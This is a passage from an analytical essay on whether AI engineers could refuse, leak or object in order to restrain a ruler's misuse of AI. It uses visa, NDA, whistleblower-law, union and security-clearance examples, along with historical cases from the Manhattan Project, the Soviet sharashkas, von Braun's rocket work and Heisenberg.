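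Bringing an engineer into the country may also become more expensive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December. In June 2026 a court in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax the president had no power to impose, and an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the government appealed (National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026)).

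Trump renewed the $100,000 H-1B visa fee in September 2026 for another year, but a California court blocked it on 30 September. The government appealed on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*, and the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. *US courts block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee as visa approvals resume* reports that the immigration agency is approving petitions without the fee for now, but intends to collect it again if the rulings are overturned.

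An engineer already working in the United States can usually change employers without the fee. But if the government abolished the 60-day grace period and won its appeals, a dismissed engineer might have to go home, and a new employer might have to pay $100,000 to bring them back. OpenAI could easily afford that for someone it pays $1.5 million a year in shares, but a small company might not be able to.

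The government can also pressure particular employers. On 8 October 2026 it stopped processing an early step in green-card applications for eight companies, including Microsoft. It accused them of abusing the visa system and mentioned no dispute over AI. Still, a ruler could use the same power against a company whose staff refused to cooperate. H-1B holders can normally stay for only six years unless a green-card application is under way, so some would eventually have to leave even if their employer wanted to keep them.

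In 2025 the US government revoked the visas of foreign students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism, so an engineer on a visa might hesitate to sign a public letter, even with a supportive employer.

These threats work best against people who are easy to replace. If only ten engineers understand a system, deporting them would stop the work just as their refusal would. The ruler would want to frighten them into continuing to work, but they might guess that the threat was a bluff.

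### Agreements to keep quiet

Engineers who leave can still warn the public, unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, a much harsher penalty than losing future ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had left that April, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company removed it and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

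OpenAI does not seem to have carried out the threat, but the threat may still have kept people quiet. It is hard to know how many, because people who stay silent do not usually disclose it. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements still bind engineers. An engineer can usually say "I resigned because I object to this contract" but may not be free to describe what the contract requires or how the model works. Those details would often be more useful to a judge or legislator than the resignation.

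### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some AI employees a legal way to report dangers. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who are punished for reporting can sue.

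The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbles on a secret project may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Using a model to list a president's opponents would probably not count, even if it endangered democracy. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

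Older laws may help more. California protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. A federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about illegality or abuse of authority connected with a contract. But an engineer who refuses an order because it is illegal is protected only if it actually is, and a court may take years to decide.

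### Unions and the right to object

A union could pay strikers and hire lawyers for them, but few American software engineers belong to one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 3 per cent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs are union members, compared with about 10 per cent of all employees.

Software engineers can strike when they have a union. In November 2024 about 600 technology staff at The New York Times walked out for a week around the presidential election. The newspaper's website and apps kept working, and the strikers returned without a contract, though they got one in December. Even a well-timed strike may do little immediate damage if the system can run for a week without the staff who maintain it.

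American law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court extended this protection to some political causes that affect people as employees, but held that a cause could be too weakly connected to their interests as employees to qualify. Engineers who protest together about long hours are protected, but those who object only to what a customer does with their model probably are not.

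Google fired several activists in 2019. Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, later argued that the law protected protests against working with immigration authorities. The parties settled, so the board never ruled on the question.

Legal protection also depends on how employees protest. Those who stay at work on full pay but refuse particular tasks generally lose it, even if they are protesting about wages. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap would have been in a weak legal position if the company had wanted to fire them. A full strike over working conditions is safer, because employers cannot fire people for joining one, though they can replace them permanently. The law does not protect supervisors, a group that may include senior engineers who direct other people's work.

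Firing organisers does not always silence them. *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, published by In These Times, includes the story of Hossam Nasr, told by Nasr himself, who lost his job at Microsoft the day after he organised the 2024 vigil for Palestinians. It notes that many dismissed technology workers are still organising years later.

Anthropic has given its staff an unusual formal vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E shares for employees, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. According to thezvi, each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. With the employees' support, the founders can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board. This gives employees some influence if the founders and the trust disagree, but does not let them reject a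 government contract.

A British union can lawfully call a strike only after a ballot, and only over a dispute that is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union because the dispute was not about its members' working conditions. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the ruling might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

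DeepMind's union organisers want a similar right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A strike for that right might therefore be lawful where a strike to end the Pentagon contract would not be.

German unions can normally strike only over issues that a collective agreement could settle, and courts have generally treated political strikes as unlawful. Elected works councils have a say in matters such as software that monitors staff, but cannot choose the company's customers.

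Individuals have somewhat more protection. In 1989 Germany's Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a drug company who had refused to help develop an anti-nausea medicine. They feared that armies would use it to keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work, but may be able to dismiss the employee if there is no other suitable work. A German engineer could use similar arguments about a military AI model, though the ruling does more to protect an objector's conscience than to stop the project.

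### Would they refuse?

Most surveys of AI staff about military work predate the current boom. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20 per cent strongly opposed work on military surveillance and 6 per cent work on logistics. At about the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals, of whom 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 24 per cent felt negative and the rest were neutral.

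A ruler might therefore get much more help with a system for searching messages than with one for killing people, though both could keep him in power. He could also describe the surveillance as counterterrorism, which many engineers would support.

In the survey Belfield cited, the think tank Doteveryone asked British technology workers what they had actually done. It found that 59 per cent of those in AI had seen product decisions that they thought could harm people or society. About a quarter of these had left as a result, which gives the figure of 16 per cent of all the AI respondents. But the survey included few AI workers, and they judged for themselves what was harmful and why they had left.

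Far fewer people seem to resign during public disputes than sign letters. In the Maven dispute, there was about one known resignation for every 330 signatures on the letter. At Google in 2026, there were about 1,000 signatures by early May and four publicly known resignations over military work by the end of October, or one for every 250 signatures. Some people may have left quietly, so the true number of resignations could be higher in both cases.

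These ratios do not show how many would join a refusal that looked likely to succeed. At OpenAI in 2023, 97 per cent of the staff threatened to leave after Microsoft offered them jobs. None of the surveys asked how many colleagues would have to refuse before respondents would refuse themselves, or whether a guaranteed salary and legal help would change their minds. Those answers would be more useful to both a strike organiser and a ruler than the number who dislike military AI.

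## Security clearance, vetting and the division of knowledge

A ruler who expects refusals can try to prevent them by choosing staff who are unlikely to object and telling them as little as possible about the project. Most governments already run secret work this way, mainly to keep out spies, and AI companies have begun to copy them.

### Getting and losing a clearance

In the United States, people cannot apply for their own security clearance. An employer has to decide that a job requires access to classified information and start the process, according to *FAQS* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out about 95 per cent of the government's background investigations. Even people with a clearance may see a particular secret only if they need it for their work.

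Officials judge applicants for security clearance by the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 areas, including foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal conduct. Applicants must be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", and any doubt counts against them. Since no test can prove loyalty, officials look for signs of disloyalty, such as sympathy with people who use illegal means to influence the government or to stop its officials from doing their jobs.

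Signing a petition doesn't fit that description, but joining an illegal sit-in at a military data center might. As written, the same guideline could also disqualify someone who helped a president take away other people's constitutional rights. But the officials who apply it work for the executive branch, and the president is not subject to it.

Investigators used to re-examine people with clearances every few years. In June 2026 DCSA replaced nearly all of these reviews with continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Software now constantly checks records for new problems, so an engineer's arrest at a protest could prompt questions within days.

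ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that a contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that much of the official data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays.

These delays give engineers who already have a clearance more bargaining power, because an employer can't immediately replace them with someone who doesn't. But many other people also have clearances. About 5.5 million were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, and only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had jobs that used it, according to ClearanceJobs. Some of the remaining three million or so could serve as replacements, though nobody publishes how many could run an AI system. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted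 Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the count includes people who have left their jobs and omits four intelligence agencies.

A president can also grant clearances before vetting is finished. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered immediate temporary Top Secret clearances for White House staff whose background checks were unfinished.

People who lose a clearance can appeal. If the appeal fails, they must wait at least a year for reconsideration, which only an employer can request, according to DCSA. They therefore need to find an employer willing to support someone who cannot yet do the job. Even an unresolved question about a clearance can stop an employee from moving to another secret project. A revocation may end the career of an engineer who has worked only on classified systems, though AI engineers can usually find work that needs no clearance.

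Governments have used their power over security clearances against critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. The company said this affected fewer than ten employees, but the suspension gave other employers reason to fear losing government work if they hired a critic.

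### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Many stayed only briefly, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 had worked on it by August 1945.

About 20 per cent of the construction workers at Hanford, in Washington state, left each month, and three resigned for every one the managers fired. They cited illness, bad conditions and low wages, among other reasons. The project survived because managers could keep hiring people who did not need to know what they were building. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most, and they would have been much harder to replace.

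Most workers had no idea what the project was for, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, young women, most of them straight from high school, watched dials and adjusted knobs on machines that separated uranium. They did not know they were helping to make a bomb, so they had no chance to refuse. In a production contest they beat a team of scientists, who kept stopping to investigate small faults. Dividing the work into simple steps kept it secret and also made the workers easier to replace.

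The secrecy around the Manhattan Project extended to people who might have restrained it. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, agreed to the war secretary's request to stop asking about the project. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

The scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were making, because Oppenheimer had persuaded the army to let them discuss the whole problem. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave.

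The head of intelligence at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that it was nonsense, partly because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The head of intelligence conceded this but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and work on the bomb continued without him.

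Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. But if others left with a cover story like his, historians might not know. His colleagues could not learn from his example at the time because the cover story hid his reason for leaving.

Secrecy was not the only reason for their silence. Around the same time, the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss whether to continue, and Oppenheimer persuaded people there that they should. The most common reason Rotblat heard for staying was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

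Objectors at the project's Chicago laboratory were better organised. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent copies to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer objected and the petition did not circulate there.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the security rules required. It reached the army on 24 July, and Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to the war secretary's office. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference and almost certainly never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army told him it was secret.

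Truman might well have ignored Leo Szilard's petition even if it had reached him, since his advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration of the bomb. The signers had not threatened to stop work, and the Chicago laboratory had by then finished most of its part. People at Los Alamos had more power to delay the bomb, but the petition had not been allowed to circulate there.

### Loyal units and spare ones

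Dictators have long chosen and divided their soldiers to guard against refusal. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had stayed in power. These rulers gave the most sensitive commands to relatives or to people from their own sect or region. They also built a second armed force outside the regular army, such as Iraq's Republican Guard, and set up several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. The second force only had to hold off a rebellious unit long enough for others to see that a coup might fail.

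This makes a ruler's forces somewhat less competent, because loyal officers are not always good ones and units that distrust each other fight badly together. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), found that states that did more coup-proofing than their opponents tended to fight less effectively. But rulers can relax these measures when they need to. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam Hussein allowed more realistic training and promoted more capable officers late in Iraq's war with Iran, and his army improved.

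A ruler could apply the same methods to AI by training two crews to run the same system and having each check the other's work. If one refused, the other could take over. Buying models from several companies, as Forethought recommends for military AI, could protect the public from a disloyal supplier, but it could also let a ruler replace a supplier that refused.

Loyal but mediocre engineers would be less likely to invent a better model, so a ruler competing with another country might have to employ some capable people he did not fully trust.

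### Tents and government projects

AI companies have tightened their security mainly because they fear theft. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were checking staff and recruits more carefully because of the threat of Chinese espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to help businesses in China.

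In July 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI used "information tenting", which let only selected employees know about certain projects. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI had also put fingerprint locks on some rooms and kept some technology on computers with no outside connection.

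These measures make it harder for a spy to steal a model, but also harder for employees to find out about a project they might oppose. The protest against Project Maven grew after people outside the project heard about it on an internal mailing list. If Google had limited knowledge of Maven to the employees its managers picked to work on it, only they could have objected.

Secrecy can be useful to a ruler even when it hides only part of a project. An engineer can make a model search documents faster without knowing whether the documents are medical records or a list of dissidents. Knowledge is therefore easier to divide in work on general-purpose AI than in a bomb factory, because the same improvement has so many harmless uses.

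Some people want the government to run the most advanced work. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that leading AI researchers would end up in a secure government project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match or surpass people at every mental task. Trump launched the more modest Genesis Mission a year later. It connects the national laboratories' data and computers for scientific research, but private companies still build the leading models.

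Moving AI development into one secret project would protect it better from foreign spies, but engineers would have no rival employer doing the same work, and fewer outsiders would know enough to question it. Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought wants it to plan safeguards against a coup from the start.

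### Models on classified networks

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what customers ask, look for misuse and close an account. On a classified network, the requests may be secret, so employees without clearance cannot read them and their cleared colleagues cannot describe them.

If the network has no outside connection, the company also loses control of the model. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it could not remotely change Claude or switch it off once the model was on the Pentagon's classified systems. It was trying to show that it could not sabotage military operations, but the same limits would prevent its engineers from stopping misuse they discovered.

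The people who build an AI system might never learn how it was used. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment on whether the report was true. Most of its employees presumably had no better way to find out than the public did.

OpenAI said that under its Pentagon agreement, it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees who have security clearances. If those employees can see enough to recognise misuse and have the authority to stop it, OpenAI has more control than Google, which has no veto. But the government decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it from anyone who objects.

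### Leaks and smaller crews

Vetting has never kept out everyone who might cause trouble. Security officers at Los Alamos falsely accused Rotblat of spying for the Soviet Union while missing two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who did pass it secrets.

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied documents about the National Security Agency's mass surveillance and gave them to journalists in 2013. Two years later Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Unlike a strike, the leak did not require most of Snowden's colleagues to join him. A leak can therefore work even where refusal would need many people to take part, but only if a legislature, a court or the public can still act on the information.

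People with clearances have also objected lawfully. In 2019 a CIA officer reported Trump's pressure on Ukraine's president to an inspector general, and the House of Representatives impeached Trump. The Senate acquitted Trump, who later dismissed the inspector general. Harrison Mann, an army officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency, resigned over American support for Israel's war in Gaza and explained his reasons publicly in 2024.

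Keeping people ignorant of the purpose of their work can slow it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos did calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Practice and better methods must have helped too, but Feynman thought that knowing the purpose had transformed the group.

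Strict vetting also keeps out people a project may need. Normally only citizens can get an American clearance, and many of the country's AI researchers come from abroad. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, needs 300 of them to keep inventing new models and has no replacements. By the formula used earlier, the work stops only if more than 70 per cent refuse. If only 400 can get a clearance, the work stops if just over 25 per cent of them refuse. The ruler may still be better off, because the 400 are less likely to refuse, but he has far fewer people to spare.

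Security rules can also restrain the people in charge. Forethought recommends securing models that have no safeguards so that nobody, including a company's senior executives, can use them without authorisation. A chief executive who wanted to train a hidden loyalty into a model would then need other people's approval, and some of them might refuse or report him.

A rule requiring approval for access does little to restrain a chief executive who can appoint whoever gives the approval. The American procedure for launching missiles has a similar weakness, because two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can order the launch. The rule could restrain a chief executive only if some of the people who control access answered to somebody he could not dismiss.

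## Engineers who worked for authoritarian governments

A dictator who employs only engineers he trusts may run short of good ones. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both depended on technical staff who had doubts about the regime, and kept them working with good pay, appeals to patriotism, interesting problems, threats and prison. Historians have no count of how many refused. The known cases of open refusal are few, and they rarely stopped the ruler from getting something he badly wanted.

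### Fear and replacement

In 1928 the Soviet secret police accused 53 mining engineers at Shakhty, a town in the North Caucasus, of sabotaging industry. Their trial rested on confessions, and *From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky, 2011) describes signs that the police had used threats or torture. One defendant tried to withdraw his confession in court. The judges sentenced 11 men to death, and the state shot five of them.

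These engineers had not refused to work, but the older generation often criticised the government's plans. Peter Palchinsky, among the most outspoken, warned against building giant hydroelectric dams without detailed surveys or an estimate of the cost of transmitting the power. He also complained about accidents and bad housing. The police arrested him in 1928 and secretly executed him on 24 May 1929, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*. At a second big trial, in 1930, prosecutors named him as an early leader of a conspiracy that almost certainly never existed.

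Between 1928 and 1932 the Soviet police arrested between 2,000 and 7,000 engineers, from a profession that had numbered about 15,000. The lower figure comes from Soviet sources and is probably too low. Prosecutors charged 2,520 specialists in the Moscow region in 1931 alone, though some of those may have been technicians. In June 1928 the police suspected 20 of the 40 engineers in Smolensk, but recommended removing them gradually, "so as not to denude industry".

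Stalin wanted to stop depending on the old engineers. About 60,000 new engineers graduated during the first five-year plan, many of them workers or workers' children who owed their careers to the regime. Their courses were hurried and so narrow that a degree in designing locomotives did not qualify anyone to design railcars. Zara Witkin, an American engineer who attended a technical council in 1932, found that nobody there could work out how much material a building needed. Stalin made the old engineers replaceable, but it took about five years and lowered the quality of the work. If AI tools can bring an average programmer up to an expert's standard, a ruler today could make experts replaceable faster and with less loss of quality.

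The old engineers still had some bargaining power. By 1931 the economy was in chaos, and the government needed them badly enough to release many from prison and raise engineers' pay. In the Moscow region, the number of sabotage cases fell from 1,620 in the first nine months of that year to 56 in the last three. At Magnitogorsk, a new steel city, an average technician earned 1,527 roubles a month in 1935, compared with 407 for a typical labourer. The engineers gained no say over the dams and, according to Vidumsky, largely stopped criticising in return for their better treatment.

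### Prison

From around 1930 until the 1950s, the Soviet secret police ran prison design bureaus, known as sharashkas, where convicted scientists and engineers worked mainly on weapons and other military technology. Prisoners also helped design the secret police's headquarters in Leningrad in 1931–32, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia.

For Soviet engineers who worked in prison design bureaus, known as sharashki, the alternative was usually a labour camp. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, nearly died in the Kolyma goldfields before the police moved him to a sharashka in 1940. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes a group in Moscow's Lubyanka prison who offered in 1937 to build weapons if the state did not send them to Siberia. This story may be too neat, since prison bureaus had already existed for years, but the bargain it describes was real.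 Prisoners in a sharashka lived much better than those in the camps and could hope for release if a design succeeded.

It is hard to tell whether these engineers did worse work than free engineers would have. Harrison's *The Market for Inventions* uses Soviet archives to study about 30 projects for new kinds of aircraft engine between 1932 and 1946. Most failed, including all ten attempts to power aircraft with steam turbines, but other countries were trying steam too. Overall, Soviet designers, some of them prisoners, kept the army close to the best military technology in the world. Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war, while under arrest.

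Harrison suggests that terror may even have helped officials identify talented designers. Officials knew less than the designers and often took years to tell a talented one from a time-server. The danger may have discouraged mediocre people who wanted a comfortable job, while the most committed carried on because they cared more about building aircraft than about a quiet life. This is only a conjecture, and it relies heavily on the careers of people who survived. Nobody seems to have compared the output of prison bureaus with that of similar free ones.

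The arrests damaged Soviet rocketry. Research stopped completely after the police arrested Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko in the Great Terror of 1937–38. At another rocket bureau, staff denounced one another until the bureau collapsed.

Fear also harmed ordinary industrial work. Engineers could be charged with sabotage over almost any breakdown, so they avoided making decisions. Witkin spent three days going from office to office looking for someone who would take responsibility for approving a lumber depot. In a 1984 article on slavery, the economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued that threats can make people work harder but also make them anxious and careless, so overseers who need careful work tend to offer rewards too. This fits the sharashkas, which combined the threat of the camps with better food and a chance of freedom.

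A ruler could probably coerce AI engineers this way if he could check their results as easily as he could see whether an aircraft flew. He can measure how fast a model runs, or how many known dissidents it picks out of a test set. But a weakness that an unwilling engineer left in the security software is much harder to find. He would need other experts to look for it, and they might sympathise with the engineer.

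The economists Gerhard Toews and Pierre-Louis Vézina found that areas around Gulag camps with more educated prisoners are richer today, according to the American Economic Association's *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (2025). The prisoners' skills evidently outlasted the camps, but this finding is poor evidence of how well the prisoners worked while they were held there.

### Privileges, patriotism and the Soviet bomb

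Most of the leading scientists who built the Soviet atomic bomb were free and lived very well. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, that the state could let several thousand people live comfortably, with their own cars and country houses, as David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The designers also expected prison or execution if the bomb failed. At lower levels, the project used forced labour. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that the Central Asian uranium works had 2,295 prisoners by August 1945. The police had decided to send geologists, chemists and mechanics there from other camps.

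Many of the scientists believed in the work. The war with Germany had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and the scientists did not want the United States to be the only country with the bomb. Siddiqi (2014), in *Stalin's scientists*, complains that Westerners tend to see Soviet science as a simple matter of good and evil. A physicist on the bomb project could be patriotic, well paid, fascinated by the problem and frightened all at once, so we often cannot tell which motive kept him there.

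Lev Landau, who had spent a year in prison before the war, did calculations for the Soviet atomic bomb partly because he thought the work protected him. After Stalin died in 1953, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid, and he stopped working on the bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa had left the project in late 1945, after quarrelling with Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran it. Stalin took away Kapitsa's institute but let him live. The project continued without Kapitsa, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

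Andrei Sakharov stayed much longer. He joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, when he thought the Soviet Union needed the weapon to balance American power. The state gave him its highest civilian honour three times. At a dinner after a successful test in 1955, he proposed a toast, hoping that such bombs would never explode over cities. The marshal in charge of the test answered with a crude joke, meaning that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

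In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a nuclear test that he considered unnecessary and that would spread radioactive fallout. He appealed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, but the test went ahead. After his essay calling for intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968, the government barred him from secret work, and in 1980 it exiled him to Gorky for nearly seven years.

By then the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and plenty of people to maintain them, so Sakharov could no longer withhold anything essential. An engineer who turns against a ruler after finishing an AI model would be in much the same position. But Sakharov could reach Khrushchev, and later a worldwide audience, because he had built the bomb, and hardly anyone would have heard of him if he had refused to work on it in 1948.

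### Rockets and forced labour

Wernher von Braun wanted to build spaceships, and in 1932, when he was 20, the German army offered him money to develop rockets. By the end of the decade he was technical director of a huge research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. He joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and the SS in 1940. He later said that refusing to join the party would have meant abandoning his life's work.

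That work led to the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London, Antwerp and other cities. From late 1943, concentration camp prisoners assembled it in tunnels near Nordhausen. About 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 people who passed through the camps there died, though not all of them had worked on the rocket. V-2 attacks killed around 5,000 people. Michael Neufeld points out in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) that more people died making the rocket than in the attacks.

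Von Braun visited the tunnels, and in August 1944 he wrote that he had been to the Buchenwald camp to look for skilled prisoners. He tried to get better conditions for one of them, a French physicist, but there is no record of him trying to end the use of forced labour. In March 1944 the Gestapo had arrested von Braun, partly for saying that he would rather build a spaceship. His army superior and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, got him released within about two weeks because the rocket programme needed him. Being hard to replace helped von Braun escape punishment, but he did not use that leverage to protect the other prisoners.

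Some of the prisoners who built the V-2 resisted by loosening screws or spoiling electrical parts. The SS hanged about 200 people it accused of sabotage. The rocket often failed even without sabotage, so nobody can tell how many failures the prisoners caused.

Von Braun's choices suggest that a ruler could win the help of AI researchers who love their work for its own sake without converting them to his cause, if he could offer them enough computers and an interesting problem. Most of them could work for other employers, though, whereas in Germany only the army would pay for large rockets.

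### Did Heisenberg hold back?

Germany never came close to an atomic bomb, although it had Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but would take years, and asked for so little money that Speer was surprised. Germany continued a small reactor research programme.

Thomas Powers argues in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately discouraged the German atomic bomb project. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose thinks Heisenberg would have built a bomb but misunderstood the physics. Mark Walker, another historian, argues that the physicists did what the state asked of them, and that officials reasonably concluded a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war.

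The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first doubted the news and seemed to think a bomb would need tons of uranium, which makes it unlikely that he had worked out how to build one and kept it to himself. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague, said they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, replied that he did not believe it. Walker's explanation fits this evidence best, but some of the group may still have been glad not to try harder.

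If Heisenberg did exaggerate the difficulty of building an atomic bomb, he could get away with it because no one had yet built one. A ruler who wants AI to search private messages can point to existing models, so his engineers could hardly claim the task was impossible. Researchers trying to invent something new could more easily delay the work on purpose.

People who work slowly on purpose usually hide it from their bosses, and therefore from historians. René Carmille ran the punch-card statistics office of Vichy France, which collaborated with Germany. Edwin Black writes in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that Carmille volunteered to process a census of Jews, then delayed it and kept his machines from recording religion. The Germans arrested Carmille in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp. How much of the delay was deliberate is hard to prove, but if he had not also worked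 for the resistance, historians might have assumed that his office was inefficient. Many more people may have done what he did, which is the best reason to doubt that engineers nearly always obeyed.

### Leaving Russia

Emigration can hurt a regime more than refusal at home. From 1933 the Nazis dismissed roughly 15 per cent of Germany's academic physicists, mostly because they were Jewish, and many went abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. Because the regime had forced most of these people out, their loss shows how much talent is worth but not how many engineers would leave on principle.

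More Russians had a choice after their country invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) followed very active software developers who had been in Russia a year before the invasion. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from similar countries in the region not directly involved in the war. Another 13.2 per cent had hidden their location, so more may have left. Wachs estimates that the number of developers in Georgia rose by 94 per cent.

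The Russian government tried to keep the IT workers who remained. In March 2022 it cut the tax on IT companies' profits to zero for almost three years, offered their staff cheap mortgages and let many young IT workers postpone military service. When President Vladimir Putin called up reservists that September, the defence ministry exempted some IT specialists. The state gave up money and soldiers to keep these workers, so it evidently thought they were hard to replace.

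That December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad but that 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies. He had reason to play down the losses, but remote work would explain why the exodus did so little visible damage. Some people had left to avoid the draft or because a foreign employer moved them, and they might have been willing to keep helping the state.

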